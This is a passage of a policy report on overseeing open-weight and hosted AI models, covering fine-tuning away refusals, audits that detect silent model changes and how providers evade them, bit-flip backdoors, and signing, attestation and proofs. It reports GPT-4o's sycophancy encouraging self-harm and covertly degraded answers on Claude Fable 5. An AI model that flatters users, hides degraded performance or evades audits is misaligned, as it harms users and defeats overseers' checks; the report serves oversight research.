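Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against anyone who can fine-tune the model and has at least moderate skill. The rating is deliberately harsh, because Ansari judges each control as a whole and gives no credit for parts that run outside the model. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

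When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the provider's service, the model may stop refusing harmful requests, but the provider keeps some control because it runs the servers. It can pass every answer through a separate filter that the customer's training did not change, and it can close the customer's account. A regulator can reasonably make permission to operate depend on those controls. Outsiders may not be able to confirm which model the provider is running, which is a separate problem.

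Someone who downloads a model's weights controls the model, the software and the machine it runs on. Casper and colleagues note that it is useful for developers to publish filters alongside open weights, but that anyone who has the model can easily disable them. The filters protect careful users from accidents but do not prevent deliberate misuse.

### What can still be done after weights are public

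People find and download models through sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, and Tse and colleagues regard these sites as the main place where oversight can still happen. Removing a dangerous model from the large sites makes it considerably harder to find. But Hugging Face hosts so many models that it struggles to identify those that break its rules, and someone can upload a modified copy of a removed model under a new name.

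Software can sometimes infer from the weights alone which model a variant descends from. This would help a site enforce orders, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, that extend to modified versions. An uploader can defeat these methods with some effort, so they will mostly catch people who don't try to hide a model's origin.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have much more control than a download site. They can identify customers, monitor use, filter answers and stop serving a model the same day. Duties on these hosts, such as those Narayanan and Kapoor propose, would cover a large share of ordinary use, since the biggest models need expensive hardware most people would have to rent. They would also restore controls outside the model, such as monitoring and filtering, that are lost when its developer publishes the weights. A host in a country without such duties could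 still offer the unfiltered version.

Licence terms are the weakest of these tools. A developer can forbid users to remove safeguards, which gives it a legal claim against an established business that does so but wouldn't deter a criminal. Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. The next user may then never see the terms.

None of these measures can be applied to a copy on a private machine. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made the hosted GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

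A model can run without contacting its developer, even on a computer with no internet connection. The developer could put an off-switch in the software that runs the model, but the computer's owner can use different software. The developer could also train the model to stop working on command, but the owner could train that behaviour away or never send the command. Anyone who has a copy of the model can also make more. Ansari concludes that there is no shared means of monitoring models that run this way, and that only controls on the chips could fill that gap.

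Developers could avoid the problem by never releasing the weights in a usable form. They might lock a model to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs without the weights being decrypted. Casper and colleagues note that such a release no longer counts as open-weight. Encrypted computation is also practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

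The largest models have some natural protection because fine-tuning and running them takes money and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they explain that this protection is limited, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users then only have to download it.

### Thresholds and conditions for open-weight models

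The European Commission's one-third threshold for computing power will miss nearly all of these changes, because fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove refusals and compression needs no further training. If regulators use safety tests as the trigger instead, the tests should cover behaviour outside the area of the update and change often enough that nobody can train a model just to pass them. Hidden triggers will still get past some tests, which is a good reason to also require separate filters on hosted models.

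A rule that ends permission when safeguards fail works badly for open weights, because its result doesn't show whether a release was dangerous. If applied literally, it would end permission for almost any capable open-weight model within days, as soon as someone published a version without refusals. If the regulator checked only the developer's official file, the rule would almost never take effect, because the model in that file would still refuse harmful requests.

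The regulator should instead decide before release, and assume that someone will remove the model's refusals. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes and reported that the resulting versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. OpenAI ran this test itself, so a regulator would want outsiders to repeat it with more attacks, including compressing the model and giving it documents at the time of use.

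Tse and colleagues would also set a lower limit on capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, so a capability that is acceptable behind a provider's filters might be unacceptable in a model whose weights are public. Their framework deserves some credence because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models and would have to meet the stricter standard.

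Blocking one model achieves little if people can already download another that is just as dangerous. Under the framework, the regulator would therefore compare each release with what is already available. But small increases in risk can add up across releases, as they do across updates to one system, so the regulator should also compare each release with a fixed earlier baseline.

Staged release gives a developer more time to fix faults for every user, or withdraw the model, before it publishes the weights. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave vetted security partners access first, then offered the model more widely over the internet, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A regulator could build on this by granting revocable permission for hosted access and requiring separate permission to publish the weights, with a higher standard of evidence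 because nobody can reverse publication.

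## Whether outsiders can detect changes to a hosted model

Because the provider controls the servers, conditions on a hosted model are enforceable but hard for outsiders to check. Customers send text and get text back, but they cannot inspect the model files used to produce it.

### What a provider can change

A provider can retrain a hosted model without changing its name. It can rewrite the model's standing instructions, loosen a filter, store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, or send some requests to a cheaper model when traffic is heavy. New chips or serving software can also change the answers slightly, even if nobody intends it.

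Businesses usually reach hosted models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each model has its own address, called an endpoint. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, so two endpoints with the same name may behave differently. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a seller can profit by advertising a large model while running a smaller one.

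### An early audit and the dispute over it

In 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could identify primes among 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

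GPT-4 may not have lost any arithmetic ability. The June version labelled almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a test where half the numbers are composite. It skipped the step-by-step reasoning it was prompted to give, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four. The March version had also needed this reasoning, scoring only 59.6% when it wasn't prompted for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued at the time that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

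The figures mostly support them, although the study doesn't show whether a differently worded prompt would have restored the June version's accuracy. A business that relied on the old prompt would have got wrong answers either way, but the difference between changed behavior and lost ability matters more to a regulator. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions between March and June. A regulator should not mistake this apparent safety improvement for lost ability, because fine-tuning can undo such refusals.

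Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions side by side because OpenAI offered both under separate dates. After a silent update, an auditor can test only the new version and has to compare it with whatever answers someone saved from the old one.

### How a two-sample test works

Any model's score varies a little from one test to the next, so an auditor needs to know whether a fall is larger than chance would produce. A two-sample test answers that question:

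1. Send the model a set of prompts and record the share it answers correctly.
2. Send the same number of prompts later and record the new share.
3. Calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if nothing had changed.
4. Divide the observed gap by the standard error to get a z-score.

At the usual 5% level, a gap counts as significant if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. An unchanged model would produce a gap that large in about 5% of comparisons.

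Suppose a model answered 84% of prompts correctly when a regulator approved it and answers 80% correctly now. If each test uses *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the average score, 0.82.

| Prompts in each test | Standard error | z-score | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.43 percentage points | 4 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 1.6 | No |
| 2,000 | 1.21 percentage points | 4 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 3.3 | Yes |

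The fall is the same size in both rows. With 500 prompts, the auditor cannot rule out chance, but that doesn't show the model is unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 84% to 80%, the auditor would need about 1,450 prompts in each test. A rule that let providers pass by showing "no significant change" would therefore reward them for running small tests. The regulator should set the smallest change that matters and require enough prompts to detect it.

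This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If the auditor uses the same prompts both times, they can often detect a smaller change by comparing the answers prompt by prompt.

### Testing whole answers

Accuracy scores miss changes that leave the number of correct answers roughly the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full text of the answers instead. In the standard version of the test, the auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of the model, and about ten more to each from the endpoint. Software then scores each pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they contain the same token. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's about as closely as the trusted copy's answers resemble each other.

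To check whether chance could explain a gap in resemblance, the software can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and measure the gap again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only three shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test detected changes such as lower precision and hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. This worked even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor can detect an update without guessing its subject.

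Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from Meta's model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.

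A failed test shows a difference, but not its cause or whether the answers are worse. On coding problems, endpoints whose answers differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate.

The audit also depended on Meta having published the weights, which gave the researchers a trusted copy. Nobody outside the provider has a trusted copy of a closed model. A regulator that wants to check later whether a closed model has changed should therefore save a large set of the model's answers on the day of approval, or require the provider to keep the approved version available for comparison.

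### How a provider can evade the tests

To study what a dishonest provider could do, Cai and colleagues first trained classifiers to tell a model's normal output from its output at lower precision. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Lowering the precision also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a common test of general knowledge at full precision and 77.8% at lower precision.

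Auditors can't rely on asking a model what it is, because the provider can instruct it to give another model's name. A provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. To make this harder, auditors should use ordinary customer accounts and write new prompts that look like normal traffic.

A substitution is harder to detect when the provider makes it for only some requests. When a provider sent only 20% of requests to a lower-precision version, the test that Gao and colleagues developed flagged it no more often than it would flag an honest provider. The test still limits the profit from cheating, because a provider that diverts a fifth of its requests can save at most a fifth of its computing costs. It gives much less protection against safety problems, because a version without safeguards could do serious harm while answering one request in five.

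Honest providers can also fail these tests. Cai and colleagues ran two open-weight models on their own machines and compared the outputs with those from commercial APIs, always choosing the most likely token. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Auditors have since applied similar methods to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to maths and science questions that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own versions. It warns that passing such a test does not certify that a reseller is honest. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) uses 16 models from ten families to test a method that also estimates the share of requests a seller diverts to another model. That estimate would be useful to a regulator, because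 a seller that diverts half of its requests calls for a different response from one that diverts 1%.

### Tracking probabilities over time

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These numbers contain much more information than the text, because a small change to the weights can shift them without changing which token the model writes.

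Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built a very cheap monitor on this idea, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities of the possible tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the monitor repeats the request, averages each token's probability and compares the averages from two periods. A shuffling test like the one for whole answers can then show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

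In trials on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, the monitor could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks with the monitor would cost about $0.14 a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the whole-answer test. The monitor was worse at detecting LoRA adapters. One step of LoRA training moved one model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, so an auditor could miss a lightly trained adapter.

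Chauvin and colleagues ran the monitor on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers therefore never learned how many of the 37 were real, or what caused them.

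This method works only if providers allow it. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned the probabilities. Anthropic's API did not return them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. In September 2025, OpenAI stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there. A regulator could solve this problem cheaply by requiring providers to give accredited auditors the probabilities.

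### False alarms and harmless changes

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single test but too high for continuous monitoring. An auditor who tests one unchanged endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year and should expect about 438 false alarms. Testing 189 endpoints at that rate would produce about 227 a day. A provider that lost its permission after each alarm would almost never be in service.

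Chauvin and colleagues used a far stricter threshold. Each hour, their monitor compared the last 24 readings with the 24 before them. It raised an alarm only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This threshold filters out most random variation but makes small changes easier to miss. A provider that altered its model in many small steps might never trigger an alarm, because each comparison covers only two days. The auditor should therefore also compare current readings with those saved at approval, just as a provider should compare each update with the approved version.

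Many real changes are harmless. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits up text. Moving a model to different chips, applying a security patch, or training the model to refuse dangerous requests more often can also trigger an alarm.

Some harmful changes would not set off an alarm. If a provider switched off its filter for questions about biological weapons, the reply to "x" would probably stay the same. The regulator therefore also needs to schedule safety tests when there has been no alarm. The monitor is useful for deciding when to run a proper safety test, but an alarm alone is poor grounds for suspending a model.

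### Who noticed in practice

Companies have described four incidents in which a hosted model changed in ways that users did not expect or could not see. No statistical test by outsiders uncovered any of these changes.

| Incident | What changed | Who noticed | Time until the company acted | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model's training | Users | Three days | Restored an earlier version |
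| Grok, May 2025 | Standing instructions | Users | About a day | Reversed the change |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Request routing and server software | Users | About a month for the longest fault | Fixed three faults |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits on certain requests | Readers of the company's own report | Two days | Made the restriction visible |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version back by the next day, and that OpenAI blamed the problem partly on giving too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings during training. At the time,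 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The change was easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversation. It also broke a written standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. A regulator could have treated the update as a failure of behavioural integrity without inventing a new rule.

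In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. It reversed the change and promised to publish the instructions. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents that year in which X users received a version of Grok with altered instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders spot mistakes in them, but it doesn't prove that the servers are using the published text.

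**Claude's infrastructure faults.** During August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. The problem looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the three faults Anthropic eventually found: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software chose lower-quality responses too often.

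A fault affected a small share of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September, according to a company notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). InfoQ reports that a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic had deployed fixes for every cause it had found by 12 September and closed the incident five days later, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). The company said it never reduces quality because of demand, and admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice the problems.

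The faults were in the infrastructure around the model, so a hash of the weights would probably have matched throughout. Partial faults are also hard for outsiders to detect, as Cai and colleagues found when they mixed two versions of a model. Anthropic could have monitored each type of server separately, which outsiders could not do.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page report on the model. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as those about training infrastructure or AI chip design. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or applying an adapter. Anthropic would not tell the user, and Fable 5 would keep answering instead of passing the request to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect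 about 0.03% of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers called the limits "secret sabotage." Anthropic apologised and changed the policy. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says that flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. The next day, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

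In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the limits because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can cover fewer requests and reach users sooner, with very few false positives. But a researcher who got a weak answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had intervened, and anyone testing Fable 5's abilities in that area would have underestimated them.

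Outsiders learned about these limits only because Anthropic disclosed them. The limits would have affected about 0.03% of requests, so a monitor that sent general prompts would almost certainly have missed them. An auditor who guessed the right subject would still have needed an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. A rule on notice should therefore require the provider to describe the policy in a report and to tell users when it restricts an individual answer.

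### Pinned versions, change logs and notice

Version pinning lets a customer keep using a particular dated version of a model after newer ones appear. No changes were detected on OpenAI's endpoints, which suggests that a provider can keep its models stable for months. Pinning would help the doctor in Ferrario and Hatherley's example, who needs time to learn when a new version of a diagnostic tool can be trusted. It also gives an auditor a fixed version to compare with the latest one.

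But a pinned model keeps its faults, and an attacker can choose an old version with a known weakness. Providers should therefore pin the weights and any instructions that shape ordinary behaviour, but remain free to update filters and fix security holes. If a fault can be fixed only by retraining, the provider should withdraw the pinned version on a short deadline. Keeping many old versions available also costs money, so a guaranteed period of perhaps a year would be more realistic than a permanent right.

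Advance notice suits planned changes. A provider could announce a retrained model 30 days before making it the default and let customers and auditors try it first. This might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before it reached hundreds of millions of people. Notice would not have helped with the unauthorised edit to Grok or the faults in Claude's servers, because nobody had planned them. For these, the provider needs good internal monitoring and an earlier version ready to restore.

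Urgent security patches should be exempt from the notice period. Announcing a weakness before fixing it would help attackers find it, and even a detailed note afterwards could help them attack other providers with the same flaw. After installing the patch, the provider could send the regulator full details within, say, 72 hours and publish a brief entry saying that it had made a security change. Providers would be tempted to call every awkward change urgent, but the regulator could discourage this by checking a sample of the entries and removing the exemption from any provider that misused it.

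Change logs would also make outside monitoring far more useful. Chauvin and colleagues could do little with the 37 changes they suspected because the providers would not explain them. If providers had to log every change to weights, instructions, filters, precision and routing, an auditor could compare each alarm with the log. An alarm that matched a planned move to new chips might need only a brief check, while one with no matching entry would justify investigating and demanding the provider's internal records. A dishonest provider could still omit a change too small or too selective for an outside test to detect, so regulators may also want cryptographic proof of what the servers are running.

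## Whether a running system can prove it is the approved one

Outside tests can suggest that a hosted model has changed, but they can't establish which files its servers are running. That evidence has to come from the servers. Providers need it too, because their servers may be running altered weights without their knowledge.

### How weights change without permission

Someone who breaks into a download site can replace a model's weights file. The Coalition for Secure AI warns in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that an insider could tamper with a model earlier, between the end of training and its publication. Insiders can also change other parts of a system, as the unauthorised edits to Grok's instructions showed.

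Weights can also change after a machine has loaded them. A computer holds them in memory as bits, and a fault or an attack can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, caused such flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, with the memory's error correction turned off. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56–80%. In *SBFA* (2025), changing one bit pushed the language models Qwen, Llama and Gemma below the accuracy of random guessing. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that such damage carries over to image-and-text models built on the same language models, with relative drops in accuracy of at least 50%.

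Those researchers picked the most damaging bits, and random faults usually do much less harm. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that flipped random bits in a small language model. The model collapsed in 26 and stayed close to normal in most of the others. The risk rises with the number of faults, however. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), one fault during a run led to a crash or a wrong result 21.7% of the time, and eight faults did so 85.6% of the time. Error correction protects memory, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that faults in a chip's unprotected calculating circuits can still produce wrong results without warning.

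Regulators should worry more about changes that leave ordinary performance intact, such as a hidden backdoor, than about a model's collapse, which its provider will soon notice. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which flipping bits created such a backdoor.

### Signing a model

Model signing protects a file on its way from the publisher to the machine that will run it:

1. The publisher hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
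2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
3. The user downloads the files and checks the signature on the manifest.
4. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares each result with the manifest.

If an attacker changes one weight, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker rewrites the manifest too, the signature no longer verifies. One signature covers the whole release, so the weights from one version can't pass verification with the configuration of another.

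*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for these signatures. The format works with models of any type or size. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the format.

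A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since they were signed. It doesn't show that the model is safe, and an insider who alters the weights before signing will get a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. It also advises users to check the signature again just before loading the model into memory, in case someone has changed the files on disk.

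Many people run compressed copies of a model, often made by someone else, instead of the files that the developer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to reproduce the file bit for bit and confirm that it came from the original. They then worked out the missing settings for four repositories and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. The problem is therefore largely poor record-keeping, and download sites could reduce it by requiring publishers to state those settings.

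*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration files, which an attacker can then alter. Signing the whole bundle and checking it at the time of use exposes such changes.

Even a complete check ends before the model answers its first request, so it cannot detect whether the operator later attaches an adapter or switches off a filter, or whether a fault changes the weights in memory. The operator also runs the check, so a regulator elsewhere has only the operator's word that it happened.

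### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a distant party check what a machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates software and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the basic procedure, to which practical systems add a fresh challenge:

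1. **Measurement.** When the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier, who might be a regulator or a customer, sends a random number that nobody has used before.
3. **Report.** The hardware combines the measurements with the random number and signs the result with a key tied to the chip.
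4. **Comparison.** The verifier uses the chip maker's certificates to check the signature, confirms that the report contains the right random number, and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.

Without the challenge, a provider could save a valid report, change the software and send the old report again.

The approved list can contain several versions, which eases the conflict between keeping a system unmodified and keeping it patched. A regulator can add the patched version as soon as it is ready and remove the faulty one after a deadline, as an airworthiness directive gives owners time to make a repair. Imamura notes that verifiers can also reject any machine that has loaded a software library with a known severe vulnerability. Attestation can therefore check part of maintenance integrity as well as identity integrity.

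A measurement taken at start-up soon goes out of date if the machine can load more files. Some systems therefore hash files as the machine opens them and add each hash to a protected record that software can extend but not rewrite. A later report can then reveal an adapter that the operator loaded after start-up. It would still miss a flipped bit in memory, because that change doesn't involve opening a file.

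### What the report has to cover

Attesting only the weights would leave most of the system unchecked.

| Component | What a check of the weights alone would miss | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | An extra file that changes the model's behaviour | Each adapter, and the rule that decides which ones the software may load |
| Standing instructions | An edit like the ones made to Grok | The template and every fixed instruction |
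| Filters | A filter that someone has loosened or switched off | The filter's own weights, thresholds and settings |
| Serving code | Requests sent to a cheaper model or around the filter | The software images and start-up commands |
| GPU | A chip running with its protections off | The GPU's own attestation report |

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose attestation includes the virtual machine, the permitted software containers and their start-up commands. The measured software contains fixed values for the expected hashes of the model files. The model server starts only after another program has confirmed that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode.

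Some parts of a system change too often for a regulator to approve every version. A hospital that updates its list of clinics each morning could sign each new list, and the attested software could refuse any list without the hospital's signature. The regulator would then approve the software and the signing key once. The signature would show who changed the list, but someone would still have to check that the new entries were correct.

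### Tying a test result to a secret model

For an open-weight model, a regulator can download the files and calculate the approved hashes itself. It can't do this for a closed model, so the provider has to supply the hashes. Imamura explains that the verifier can then confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", which might be a model that nobody has tested.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link a model's hash to a test result. The provider encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its test, and each sends its files to a protected environment that neither controls. Software there runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log. When the provider later starts its service in another protected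 environment, the software loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

The auditor never sees the weights. Because the provider never sees the questions, a regulator could reuse the same set after every update, although the provider might still work out what the questions cover from repeated results.

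The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The protected environment, which had no GPU, produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Unprotected processors without a GPU cost $2.61, so the missing GPU and the protected environment each added substantially to the price. They expect GPUs that support attestation to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. A test before release or after a major update could justify that cost, because it runs far fewer prompts than a public service.

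Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, a weakness that better hardware won't fix. The regulator should therefore specify the test and its settings in advance, and require the developer to log every attempt.

### Proving an answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove that those weights produced a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

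Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less computation than repeating it. A language model spends much of its time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each table is 4,096 by 4,096. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 4,096 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*. That takes about 50 million multiplications, and if any entry in *C* is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail. Modern proof systems use related tests, with added cryptography that hides the weights and prevents the provider from choosing its answer after seeing *r*.

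Producing the proof is the slow part. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that it can produce proofs for answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion for each token. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts its proving time at 71–93 times what a standard server needs to read the same text. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress," according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

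Solberg's own system, Sable, works on Qwen models with 30–32 billion parameters. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. For comparison, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system.

| System | Model | Proving time compared with an ordinary run | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 249–341 times | Yes |
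| FlashProve | About 400 billion, with 16 billion in use per token | 71–93 times | Yes |
| Sable | 30–32 billion | 41–50 times | No |

These ratios come from different machines and baselines, so they give only a rough ranking. Sable is also unsuitable for secret models, because about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. FlashProve hides the weights but checks less. By default it proves only one token of an answer. It doesn't check the random selection of tokens, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) add that existing proofs cover the model's calculation but not the tools that an AI agent calls, so a dishonest provider could still invent a search result.

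These proofs also need exact arithmetic, but ordinary servers round numbers slightly differently from one another. FlashProve and Sable therefore rewrite the model to use whole numbers and prove the output of that version. In Sable, the rewritten model's most likely token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions on one collection of text. In FlashProve, it differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A provider that wanted to prove its answers this way would have to serve the rewritten version to customers, and the regulator would have to run its safety tests on that version too.

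Song's proposal, FlashProve-Next, would avoid the rewriting by checking a random sample of the original calculations and allowing for rounding. At its default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that providers who want to save money will replace more than that. This may be good enough for a customer who suspects a cheaper model, but a safety regulator couldn't accept it, since a few altered sentences can be dangerous. Stricter settings are available, but producing the proof then takes more computation.

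### Rechecking a sample of answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can rerun some of the prompts, but a model's output is partly random, so the same model can produce different answers. *DiFR* (2025) removes most of that randomness by having the provider and the auditor use the same seed, a starting number that determines the random choices. The auditor then compares the provider's tokens with those the trusted copy would have produced.

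Runs of an unaltered model still differ slightly because of rounding, so the method looks for more disagreement than rounding would cause. Within 300 tokens of output, it could detect that a provider had compressed a model to four bits per weight. The reported score, an AUC above 0.999, means that the method rated a randomly chosen altered sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one more than 99.9% of the time. This score is not a false-alarm rate, so the regulator would still have to decide how much disagreement counts as a failure and test that limit on servers running the unaltered model on different chips.

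The auditor can also check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a provider alters a share *f* of its answers and the auditor checks *n*, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the provider alters 1% of answers, 299 checks give a 95% chance. If it alters 0.03%, the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Fable 5 to affect, the auditor needs about 10,000 checks for the same chance. The test must then detect the alteration, which is harder when the answer is short or the change is slight.

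Random selection works only if the provider cannot predict which answers will be checked. The provider should therefore log a hash of each answer when sending it, and the auditor should choose from the log afterwards. Random selection would also make mathematical proofs affordable. At FlashProve's reported overhead, proving one answer in a thousand would add less than 10% to a provider's computing costs.

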